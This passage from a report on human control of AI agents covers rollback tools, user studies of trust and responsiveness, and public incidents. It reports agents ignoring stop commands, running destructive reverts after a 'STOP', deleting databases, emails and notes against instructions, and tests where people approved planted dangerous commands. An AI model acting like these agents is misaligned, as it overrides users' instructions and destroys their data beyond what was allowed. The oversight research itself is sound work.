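A tool's name is a poor guide to what it restores. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a rich-text editor.

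Rolling back an agent's work can erase changes that someone else has made to the same material. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it too, and the researchers then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

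The tests used small files and sequential edits, so they don't show how often a merge works in practice. They do show that matching the old state is the wrong way to judge a rollback. A good evaluation also checks that later legitimate work is still there.

After a rollback, the agent can also repeat an action that already affected the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites demonstrations in which an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint paid the same bill twice. The record of payments and sent messages therefore has to stay outside the checkpoint, where a rollback can't erase it.

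### How TaskVM carries out a rollback

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers. TaskVM, a prototype by Yang and colleagues, tries to provide rollback for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user specifies which facts should change and which must stay the same. A verifier then checks new screenshots to see whether both conditions hold. The verifier runs on the same model as the agent but doesn't see the agent's reasoning.

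Suppose the agent is moving a project briefing from Tuesday to Wednesday. After it has changed the calendar and told the team, a colleague asks for Thursday instead.

1. The user presses pause, and TaskVM halts the agent at the boundary between two steps.

2. The user changes the date to Thursday, and TaskVM raises a counter from, say, 4 to 5. The model may still be working out an action for Wednesday. When that action arrives, it belongs to period 4, so TaskVM discards it. It can't recall an action it has already sent.

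3. If the user decides to cancel the move altogether, TaskVM works out the compensating steps from its record of completed actions. It sets the calendar back to Tuesday and sends the team a correction. Using the record rather than the plan matters, because the agent may not have done everything it planned.

4. Before it starts, TaskVM shows a preview of the steps it would undo and marks the effects it can't compensate for. If the agent had already paid for a room, the payment would appear as locked.

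Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two other agents on 36 tasks in simulated applications. One acted directly from screenshots, and the other made a plan first. All three used the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every requirement | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Successful restores | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 19,960 s | 9,010 s | 6,695 s |

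TaskVM also passed the test for halting promptly on all 36 tasks. This is its most convincing result, because pausing at a step boundary doesn't require guessing how to reverse anything.

The restore figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The other two agents had no restore command, so the comparison shows that having one helps, but not that TaskVM's works well. Four successes in six trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%. In a separate stress test, one rollback case failed because of a timing fault that remains unfixed. The user study replayed recorded runs, so it can't show how reliable the restores are.

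TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, which took about four. It made fewer calls to the model, so the number of calls doesn't explain the delay. Yang and colleagues attribute it to reading the state of the applications, updating the interface and checking the screen repeatedly. The extra time is a lot for a task made up of reversible steps, but it is reasonable when the task affects other people's records.

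A screenshot is also limited as evidence, because a booking page may show the new date even if the airline's own system has not processed the change.

### Checkpoints in coding agents

Users of coding agents already have a simpler kind of rollback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. The user can later pick a prompt from a list and restore the code, the conversation or both. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same three choices for another coding agent.

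Restoring only the code preserves what the agent learned, because the conversation still contains the failed attempt. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, rewinding restores the files and leaves the conversation unchanged.

Restoring only the conversation risks the problem seen in AgentRewind's weakest version, where the text describes files that have since changed. The user should at least tell the agent to read them again. Restoring both the conversation and the files avoids this mismatch but also removes what the agent learned from the failed attempt. Claude Code then puts the user's old prompt back in the input box, where the user can conveniently add a sentence about what went wrong.

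According to the documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints leave several things unrestored:

- Changes made by shell commands, such as deleting or moving a file. CodeBuddy has the same gap.
- Most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.
- Edits by the user or by another session running at the same time, unless they affect files that the current session has also changed.
- Files that are symbolic or hard links to other files. The program skips these and shows a warning.
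- Anything whose snapshot is gone. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days by default.

The gap for shell commands probably matters most, because coding agents use them constantly. If an agent edits a program with its editing tool and then runs a command that updates the database to match, a rollback restores the old program but leaves the new database, so the two no longer match. AgentRewind closes part of this gap by tracking every file in the working folder, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services either.

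Anthropic advises users to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history. A user can commit the current files before letting the agent run commands, which makes it possible to undo most changes to code. A database outside the project folder needs its own backup.

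## Testing the controls with users: trust, perceived control and responsiveness

People can feel that they have no influence even when a control works as designed, or feel in charge when their input has no effect. User studies therefore need to separate *perceived control* (how much control people say they have) from *effective control* (how often their interventions achieve what they intended). Most of the studies below measure perceived control much better than effective control.

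### Three delays after a command

When people call an agent slow to respond, they may mean any of three delays.

| Delay | What the person notices | Example with the peg-inserting arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | A light, sound or message confirms the command | A lamp comes on when the person presses stop |
| Time to obey | The agent stops or does something else | The arm comes to rest |
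| Time until learned behaviour changes | The agent acts differently the next time, without a new command | The arm no longer presses the peg against the rim |

These delays can differ greatly within one system. An interface can acknowledge a dislike within a tenth of a second, but the learner may need 41 dislikes to outweigh 40 outdated likes. At one click every 2.6 seconds, that takes at least 107 seconds, during which the person may see no sign that any click has had an effect. Co-Explorer users who asked for quicker reactions may have meant this longer delay, which a faster controller would not shorten.

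### Advice, delay and obedience

*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, by Feigh and Krening, describes two experiments, published in 2018 and 2019, on what frustrates people who teach an agent. Each experiment involved 24 people with little or no machine learning experience.

In the first study, people spoke to agents that had to cross a simple grid world with a radioactive pit. One agent took advice about its next move. It followed each instruction for a while, then went back to choosing for itself. The other agent took critique, which software sorted into praise and criticism. People trained each agent until they were satisfied or gave up.

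Overall, people found the advice agent more intelligent and less frustrating than the critique agent. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions" with critique, especially when the agent was about to jump into the pit. The two agents also used different learning methods, so the form of the input may not explain the whole difference. Bignold and colleagues also found an advantage in naming actions rather than judging them.

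The second experiment removed that problem. Its four agents all used variants of Q-learning and differed in how they treated an instruction.

| Agent | What it did after an instruction |
|---|---|
| Single-step | Followed it for one step |
| Generalizing | Followed it for five steps |
| Delayed | Waited two seconds, then followed it for five steps |
| Probabilistic | Followed it for five steps, but only some of the time |

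People usually trained each agent for about four minutes. They found the generalizing agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most frustrating, and they rated the delayed agent lowest for speed of response, transparency and intelligence. The delayed agent differed from the generalizing one only in its two-second wait, so the delay was enough to make it seem less intelligent. It also earned less reward and needed more instructions, so people may have been judging its results as well as the delay itself.

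### When the person can't see the whole task

In the grid world, people could see everything and usually knew the best route. In 2021, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues tested similar agents in a Minecraft maze that participants could not fully see (*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*). Participants had a partly hidden view from above and a view from the agent's position, and they gave advice with the arrow keys. The first experiment had 24 participants and no hazards. The second had 30 participants, and the agent failed the task if it entered water.

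The delayed agent did much better here. People rated it about as highly as the agents that obeyed at once, and in the maze with water it caused the least frustration. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend a short delay when people have only a partial view, to give them time to decide what the agent should do next.

I doubt this follows. The delay came after the person had given an instruction, so it could only give them time to think about the next one. An agent that pauses before it needs advice and then obeys at once would give people the same time without seeming sluggish. The comparison with the grid world is also loose, because the game, the participants and the input method all changed, as did the delayed agent, which now followed each instruction for one step instead of five. In the maze with water, the delayed agent took much longer to train than the single-step agent.

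The probabilistic agent did badly in both mazes. It had a 60% chance of following each instruction, so the chance that it followed five in a row was about 8%. People kept advising it throughout the experiment, but they found it very frustrating. When participants explained what had frustrated them, 67% in the first experiment and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent did as they told it, while 33% and 47% mentioned how quickly it responded.

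In the maze, people were bothered more by an agent that ignored them than by one that obeyed late, but in the grid world the agent that obeyed late frustrated them most. A learning agent can easily seem to ignore people, because an exploratory move just after an instruction looks like disobedience. A designer can avoid this by turning off exploration for the few steps that an instruction covers.

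### Who sets the pace

Timing also affects how much control people feel they have, even when the system obeys perfectly. *Effects of timing on users' perceived control when interacting with intelligent systems* (Yu, 2019) reports three experiments on this at the University of Cambridge. In the first, 22 people memorized shapes that appeared on a screen. In the second, 22 people listened for beeps while watching a clock. In the third, 15 people checked labels that a simulated AI had given to text messages.

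Each experiment had four versions. The system presented items at irregular intervals, at regular intervals or in the person's own earlier rhythm, or it let the person set the pace throughout. Yu found that people's ratings of their control rose across the four versions in that order, and concluded that a predictable rhythm preserves people's sense of control.

Most of the rise comes from the last version. A trend test can give a significant result when one condition is far above the rest, even if the others hardly differ. Comparing the versions in pairs is more informative. There were six pairs, so Yu required a p-value below 0.0083 instead of the usual 0.05 to allow for the greater risk of a chance result.

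| Comparison of rated control | Shapes | Beeps | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular system timing against irregular timing | p = 0.044 | p = 0.455 | p = 0.861 |
| The person's own pace against regular system timing | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.004 |

Regular timing alone therefore had no reliable effect on the ratings, though an indirect measure from the second experiment gives some support for an effect. People tend to perceive a sound as coming earlier when they feel that they caused it, so Yu asked participants to read the time of a beep off the clock. By this measure, irregular timing reduced the sense of control compared with regular timing (p = 0.007). But the indirect measure correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.25), so the two may not measure the same thing.

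The wording of the question also affects what the ratings show. In at least the first two experiments, people rated themselves on a scale from "I was controlling the pace" to "The software was controlling the pace". If people who did set the pace reported high control, that mainly confirms they had noticed they were setting it.

The labelling experiment comes closest to comparing an agent that waits with one that carries on. When people set the pace, the next message appeared only after they clicked for it, much as in sequential operation. They felt less hurried than in any of the other three versions, and they didn't take longer over each label. So waiting doesn't necessarily slow the work when a person has to judge every item anyway. They also seemed to reject more of the correct labels, but no two versions differed significantly on this. The simulated AI never improved, so the experiment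 can't show how waiting affects learning.

Copying a person's rhythm was less successful. In the labelling task, three participants called this version "a bit weird" or "dumb". Most people who trained the on-screen dogs in Peng and colleagues' study also preferred a constant speed to an adaptive one. A steady pace, with a button that pauses the agent until the person is ready, is probably safer than trying to match the user's pace.

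### Clicks that ask for a response

A slow response can also change the feedback users give. In *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) varied when a news page updated its recommendations after people clicked "like". One version previewed the new recommendations when people rested the pointer on the button. The others updated at once, after every third like, or never. Eleven employees of a technology company tried all but the version that never updated in a laboratory. Online, 567 people used one version each and had five minutes to put together a reading list.

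Eight of the 11 employees preferred the preview, and nine liked the delayed update least. Yet people online clicked "like" most when the update was delayed, averaging 7.5 clicks in one delayed version and 8.5 in another, compared with about 4.8 when the page updated at once. An employee explained the extra clicks: "I was trying to get my recommendations to change."

Slow responses can spoil a learning agent's training data. If a person presses "like" three times to get a reaction, the agent records three signs of approval. A designer who sees feedback increase should therefore check how long the agent takes to react before concluding that people are more engaged.

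Clicks are also poor evidence that a control works. People clicked "like" about as often when the recommendations never changed as when they changed at once. Schnabel and colleagues cite earlier research in which having controls made people more satisfied, whether or not the controls had any effect, so a satisfaction survey could not detect a broken button in such a system.

The preview made people more selective. When they rested the pointer on the button for more than a second, they were less likely to click it than in the versions that updated immediately or after a delay. Several employees said they could see what a like would do without committing to it. A learning agent could offer a similar preview by training a copy of its policy on the proposed feedback and showing how its next few actions would change. This would be most useful for labels with wide effects, such as the Co-Explorer's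 negative zones. Some employees found the constant previews distracting, though, so an agent that makes several moves a second should show them only on request.

Nine of the 11 also preferred a version that highlighted new recommendations, because they could see that their click had had an effect. An agent could likewise mark the first action that a piece of feedback has changed. People would then know when the learning had taken effect, although the agent would not learn any faster.

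### The same recorded run with two interfaces

Yang and colleagues tested trust more formally with TaskVM, the prototype that can pause an agent between steps and undo some of its work. They asked 37 people to supervise an agent with TaskVM and, separately, with an ordinary chat window beside a view of the screen. About half used TaskVM first. Participants did three tasks with each interface, such as scheduling an event or updating a customer record, and in every task something went wrong or changed partway through.

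Yang and colleagues recorded real agent runs in simulated applications, and the study software replayed the same events, agent steps and errors with both interfaces. When a participant intervened, the software continued along a matching branch of a prepared script. If no branch matched, an operator steered the session back to the script.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 | 0.003 |
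| Felt able to stop and redirect the agent, from 1 to 7 | 5.68 | 4.43 | 0.0035 |
| Felt able to correct errors, from 1 to 7 | 5.49 | 4.59 | 0.016 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 29.8 | 39.1 | 0.094 |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s | 0.44 |
| Rollbacks | 17, by 11 people | 4, by 2 people | – |
| Interventions that were right at the intervention point | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 | 1.0 |
| Interventions that were right by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 1.0 |

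The replay rules out the possibility that TaskVM got higher ratings because the agent happened to perform better with it. The higher ratings must come from the interface and what people could do with it. But TaskVM added editable goals, a list of facts to protect, progress reports, checkpoints and a rollback button all at once, so it is unclear which of them raised trust.

The 17 rollbacks show that people wanted the function, especially as 13 came in tasks whose script didn't call for an undo. But the test used a replay, so it can't show whether the rollbacks would have worked with a live agent or whether people would control one better.

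Yang and colleagues use the equal success rates only to check that neither interface offered easier chances to intervene, and they warn against treating them as proof that the two interfaces give people the same effective control. The sample is also too small to show that the rates are equal, because a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with the data.

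By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat window, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, the chance of nobody succeeding with both would be about one in a billion. Yang and colleagues attribute the results to how individuals intervened, but people who are good at intervening should tend to succeed with both. A likelier cause is the schedule that assigned tasks and tests, which may have given each person an easy intervention with one interface and a hard one with the other. Until somebody explains the pattern, these figures are very weak evidence about effective control.

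More trust is useful only if it is justified. In some tasks, Yang and colleagues asked people what the agent had done and how sure they were of their answers. People were overconfident with both interfaces. They were about 70% confident with either one, but got every question right in only 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat window. TaskVM may have helped people understand the agent's work, but these samples are too small to tell.

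Fourteen participants came back to use TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks. Their workload ratings averaged 15.5, even lower than in the first study. But these participants had benefited most from TaskVM in that study, where it lowered their workload by an average of 24.7 points, compared with no reduction for those who didn't return. This time there was also no chat window for comparison. Their comments are more useful than the ratings. Two participants independently asked for the system to place checkpoints automatically where failures were likely, so that users wouldn't have to foresee them.

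### Why more control can lower trust

Giving people a say doesn't always make them trust a system more. Two well-known results point in opposite directions.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and allowing very small adjustments increased that likelihood almost as much as allowing large ones.

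In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), participants worked with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Those who gave the system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, even when its accuracy improved in response to the feedback.

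The studies measured different things, since a person can choose to use an algorithm without trusting it much. They also gave people different forms of control. Adjusting a forecast changes it immediately, and the person decides the final number. Giving feedback to a learner draws attention to its mistakes, while any benefit comes later and is harder to see. If that explains the different results, being able to stop, redirect or take over from a learning agent should make people more willing to use it, while being asked to grade its every move could make them less willing. Nobody has tested this prediction by comparing both forms of control on the same agent.

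A fall in trust can be reasonable, since someone who has just corrected ten errors has good reason to be careful. The Honeycutt study is worrying mainly because people's opinions didn't recover when the system improved. Showing people the system's recent success rate might help. The Dietvorst result raises a different risk, because a control that barely affects the outcome can still persuade people to rely on the system.

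### Trust while the agent is still learning

An agent that learns during use performs worst when people first use it. In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects trust. Each participant collected points by standing in a warm spot in a virtual landscape, but had to step away before blasts of cold wind that came roughly every 20 seconds. An agent learned to predict the wind and made a hand-held controller vibrate as a warning. The agent started each five-minute trial untrained.

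The study compared two agents that differed only in how finely they represented time. When the wind came at fixed intervals, the coarser agent gave useful warnings after the second blast. The finer agent eventually became more accurate, but wasn't reliably useful until about the sixth or seventh blast, around two minutes into the trial. The person nearly always waited for the coarse agent's warning before moving, but with the fine agent they often left earlier and relied on their own sense of time.

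Brenneis and colleagues suggest that how quickly an agent learned mattered more for trust than how accurate it later became. This is only a hypothesis, because the pandemic limited them to one participant, who belonged to the research team. The coarse agent also gave more warning time, which may instead be why the participant relied on it. Still, a designer can easily apply the idea by training an agent on demonstrations before a user meets it, or by telling people that it will perform poorly for the first few minutes.

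Trust also depends on what people think the agent is doing. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 43 people videos from the beginning, middle and end of an agent's training. One agent learned to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and the other, a robot arm, learned to push medication to a target. The participants only watched, so they could not look for effects of their own feedback in the agent's behaviour.

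The participants' 832 statements about the agent fell into four themes: its goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. The statements varied widely within each theme. Some people inferred that the agent was exploring or learning from feedback, while others thought that it was reasoning or that it wasn't learning at all. Hilpert and colleagues didn't measure trust or control, but these beliefs probably affect how people teach. People may correct an exploratory move because they think the agent doesn't know better, or ignore a real mistake because they think it is experimenting. A study of control should therefore ask people what they think the agent is doing.

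### A fair test of waiting against running on

None of these studies compares sequential with continuous operation in the same learning agent. A study could do so with a simulated arm that sorts objects into bins. Each placement would take two seconds, which is long enough for a person to judge it and short enough for continuous operation to save time. People could approve a placement, reject it, name the right bin, undo the last placement or stop the arm.

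In the first mode, the arm waits for the person to respond after each placement. In the second, it continues without waiting. In the third, it also continues without waiting, but at the pace recorded from another participant's session in the first mode. The third mode is slow, but the person doesn't control its pace, so it separates the effect of a slower agent from the effect of deciding when it moves. Yu's labelling experiment suggests that the person's own pace matters, but it didn't include this comparison.

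All three modes use the same algorithm, including the learner's rule for deciding which placements a click refers to. Every session starts from the same checkpoint, with the same random seed and the same objects in an equivalent order. The interface also acknowledges every command equally fast, so that faster feedback can't favour one mode.

The test should include the same errors in every mode. A live learner's mistakes soon differ because people give it different feedback, and a replay would make the errors identical but stop the agent from learning from anyone. The program should therefore override a live learner's policy at six fixed points, all within the first 200 placements, and make the same wrong placement at each point in every mode. One of the six errors should break an object, so that nobody can undo it. Some stretches should contain no planted errors, to provide a comparison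 missing from the 48-person study of confirmation points.

Three modes can come in six orders, and equal numbers of people should get each order. The agent's memory returns to the checkpoint between modes. Each mode lasts 15 minutes, since the person's time is usually the scarcest resource. If people take two seconds to respond, the waiting arm makes about 225 placements in that time and the continuous one about 450, so the report should give results both per minute and per placement.

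| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings after two minutes and at the end, and the time people spend on an optional second task |
| Perceived control | Separate ratings for stopping, redirecting and correcting the agent |
| Effective control | The share of planted errors that people prevent or put right, and how often the agent repeats an error they corrected |
| Latency | The person's reaction time, and the agent's times to acknowledge, obey and change its learned behaviour |
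| Workload | The NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance |
| Understanding | Occasional questions on whether a move was an experiment or a mistake, and how sure the person is |
| Learning | The success rate of the frozen policy over 50 placements without help |

The second task is an idea from Brenneis and colleagues. People who trust an agent can look away from it. In the waiting mode, nothing happens while they look away, so this measure can fairly compare only the two modes in which the arm carries on.

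**Number of people.** For a comparison within the same people, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The two z values come from the normal distribution and reflect the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. TaskVM's effect on perceived control over recovery was about d = 0.5. With two main outcomes, perceived and effective control, the threshold for each should be p = 0.025. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the formula then gives 38 people, and 42 would put seven in each order.

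Before they start, the researchers should decide what result would count against each mode. They could decide, for example, that waiting is worth the time it takes only if it helps people deal with at least ten percentage points more of the planted errors. With 42 people and six errors each, the margin of uncertainty would be around nine points if the errors were independent, so the study could just about settle the question.

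Waiting would fail if the data ruled out an advantage of that size and the agent also learned less in the same 15 minutes. Higher ratings of perceived control wouldn't change that conclusion, because people would feel more in control without correcting more mistakes. Continuous operation would fail if people missed at least ten percentage points more of the errors, or if twice as much practice left the agent no better at sorting. Letting more broken objects through would count against it even if it did better on every other measure, at least for work that nobody can undo.

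The condition in which the agent continues without waiting, at a pace matched to the waiting condition, could show that waiting itself improves neither error correction nor the feeling of control. If people corrected as many errors and felt as much in control in both conditions, a designer could slow the agent down instead of making it wait.

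## How stopping and recovery fail in everyday use

Most records of stopping and recovery failures in everyday use involve coding agents and other language-model agents. These agents mostly do not learn between steps, so the records provide evidence about stopping and recovery but not about control over learning.

### Thirty incidents

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public bug reports on the coding agents Claude Code (14 incidents), OpenAI's Codex (12) and Google's Gemini CLI (4). In each, either the agent crossed a boundary the user had relied on, or a control for stopping or recovery failed.

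Nobody reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before the action had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. Interventions contained the problem fully in six incidents, contained it partly in eight, and failed in another eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five incidents, and the outcome of the other three is unknown.

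Yan's selection criteria help explain the zero. Yan included a report only if the agent's action, or a change in its control settings, had real consequences, so cases where someone spotted a bad command and rejected it in time were excluded.

Yan also chose incidents that were reported in enough detail to reconstruct, so the set is most useful for showing how these failures happen, and its counts can't be used to estimate how often they happen or which product is safest. One person did all the coding and skipped a planned second pass to check its consistency. New kinds of technical fault were still turning up when Yan stopped reading, so the set is probably incomplete.

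### What people relied on and what the software enforced

People let an agent continue without asking again because they believe something will keep it within bounds. They may be relying on a rule in the software, a typed instruction, a line in the documentation or the agent's past behaviour. Yan calls the boundary a person relies on the *perceived control contract* and compares it with what the software actually enforced.

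| Gap | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control works as built, but the person can't see what it covers | 17 | Safety rules for a folder load only when the agent opens files with one particular tool |
| The person doesn't know that the agent can do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ends up in the project's version history |
| The person treats a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | A user asks to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deletes thousands of current notes |
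| The person understands the control correctly, but it fails | 3 | Gemini CLI lists 14 active rules against dangerous commands, and the agent still deletes a branch, twice |

In one of Claude Code's modes, the agent had instructions to read and write files with shell commands, which bypassed the tool that loaded the folder rules. One command wrote an invisible character into a file. The user noticed only days later, after the damaged file had reached version control and the backups, so restoring from backup brought the damage back.

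Hidden settings also blocked actions that people wanted. Some users of Codex's desktop app had given the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval. The app still rejected deletions they had explicitly authorized, and because it never asked for approval, they had no way to approve them. One user decompiled the app and found that a saved setting was overriding the one shown on screen.

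Yan concludes that most of the 30 failures call for showing people what each control covers, since more reliable controls would have helped in only a few. The split between 17 and three depends on judgement, though, because Yan counts folder rules that load through only one tool as working as built, and their users would probably call them broken. Either way, the interface should show which part of the system enforces a rule and which actions can bypass it.

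### A typed "STOP" and a destructive revert

A Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits nobody had asked for and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing. Then, without checking for unsaved work, it tried to revert its changes with `git checkout`, which can replace files with an earlier saved version.

Restoring a whole file also erases edits that the agent didn't make, as in the file tests by Waghmare and Sufi. If a user has changed 40 lines by hand since last committing the file to Git, and the agent then changes five more, restoring the committed version removes all 45 changes. Git usually can't bring them back because it never recorded them.

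The model received the typed word as text, and its response included a clean-up that the user hadn't requested. Nothing in the software prevented the agent from running more commands. An enforced stop would block every new command, including clean-up, until the user decided whether to keep the edits.

According to a *Bug Report* on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent changed several files without approval, then reverted them with `git checkout`, which also overwrote other uncommitted changes in those files.

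A stop button can cause the same loss if the designer combines it with a rollback. Another Cursor user, in *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, described pressing stop after about half an hour to check something, only for the program to remove everything the agent had done since the last prompt. These are single users' accounts, but someone replying on the forum accepted the second as "a real problem". Stopping and undoing need separate buttons, because a person who stops an agent may only want time to look at its work.

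Claude Code now has some protection against destructive reverts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automatic check reviews the agent's commands and looks for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it. Saving a copy of that work first would be safer, since the check can make mistakes.

Two other interventions in Yan's collection left the cause of the problem in place. A Codex user stopped a stalled step that was condensing the conversation, but it started again with the next message. Another user reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue", but the logs recorded 15 identical terminations.

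### A resumed session that showed an old history

Several people who resumed an interrupted task in Codex's desktop app saw the history jump back to an older point. Their later work was still in the transcript on disk, but the app didn't show it, so they risked repeating it.

Codex is open source, so Yan could check the cause in the code. The app numbers the records of each session. When a task resumes, the app reads the records backwards and skips any it can't decode. One record of the user's usage held a decimal, 82.0, which the decoder couldn't read. If this was record 120, the latest one, the app would skip it, take 119 as the latest, and number the next record 120 as well. Once two records share a number, the displayed history stops advancing.

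One user found that running the relevant code with a decimal reproduced the repeated number, while running it with a whole number did not. The developers merged a fix on 2 September 2026. It prevents new cases but doesn't repair a history that is already stuck, so affected users edited the saved files by hand.

The wrong display matters because people act on it. In a related incident, a Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and finished the work. After two more restarts, the newer conversation had disappeared and the screen again showed an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that already had real effects.

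In a third case, one component of Codex reported an error although another had already made the change. The user retried, and the agent did the work twice. Even a complete checkpoint may therefore be of little use if the user can't tell what actually happened. Yan recommends that the interface show what a resumed session will replay before offering to continue.

### Few controls between delegation and shutdown

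Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted a much larger and more varied set of 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. An incident could count under several kinds. They classed 242 incidents as high-autonomy, meaning the agent led the task while the person delegated, approved or observed. Four of the 12 kinds concern stopping and recovery.

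| Failure | All incidents | High autonomy | High-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | A design tool keeps copying Apple's weather app, and its maker, Figma, disables the whole feature |
| The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | A Cursor agent deletes a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
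| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 | An agent keeps deleting emails after repeated stop commands |
| Nobody can undo or repair the result | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erases a drive partition while clearing one project's cache |

A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent empty her inbox. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

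A working stop button would have saved most of those emails, but would hardly have helped with a deletion that takes nine seconds. The Cursor agent used an access token that somebody had issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss, however slowly anyone reacted.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people can easily hand over authority but have few ways to limit it short of switching the agent off. People who regained control often did so from outside the interface, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police. An interface could offer controls between full delegation and shutdown, such as letting the agent search but not pay. OpenAI's Operator agent, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31, but it would have returned a list if it had been allowed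 only to report what it found.

This conclusion covers what people lacked in these incidents, not how many products lack it. Failures reach the databases partly because the available controls didn't work, and neither database records whether an approval step existed. Feng and colleagues examined the interfaces directly and found that many offered interruption and takeover. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents. That suggests they missed roughly 230 in all, although the 23 fitted the existing 12 kinds.

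### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Incident collections leave out sessions where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary Claude Code sessions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn here is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
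| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy and also interrupted it more. The two go together because automatic approval changes how people object. Suppose a task takes 20 commands and the 12th is wrong. A user who approves each command can reject that one before it runs, and the data won't show an interruption, but a user who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent.

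Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Turns without approval prompts may also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt each one. The people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

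Many interruptions are routine. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% of the time because they had received enough help to carry on alone. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic did not measure whether the interruptions achieved what people wanted, so the figures show how people supervise the agent but not how much effective control they have.

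The move away from approving actions one at a time has continued. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. It then made automatic review of commands the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so the earlier figures come from a product with different defaults.

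Anthropic justified the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

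The testers probably took less care than they would have with their own projects, because mistakes in the test environment would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. But the fall from 17% to 5% matches what one would expect from people answering dozens of nearly identical questions, and it is a good reason not to rely on frequent prompts as a safeguard.

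People are more critical when they review a whole plan, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste more than danger, but a few well-placed checks still seem likely to get more attention than a prompt for every command. The automatic check still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

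### The Replit deletion

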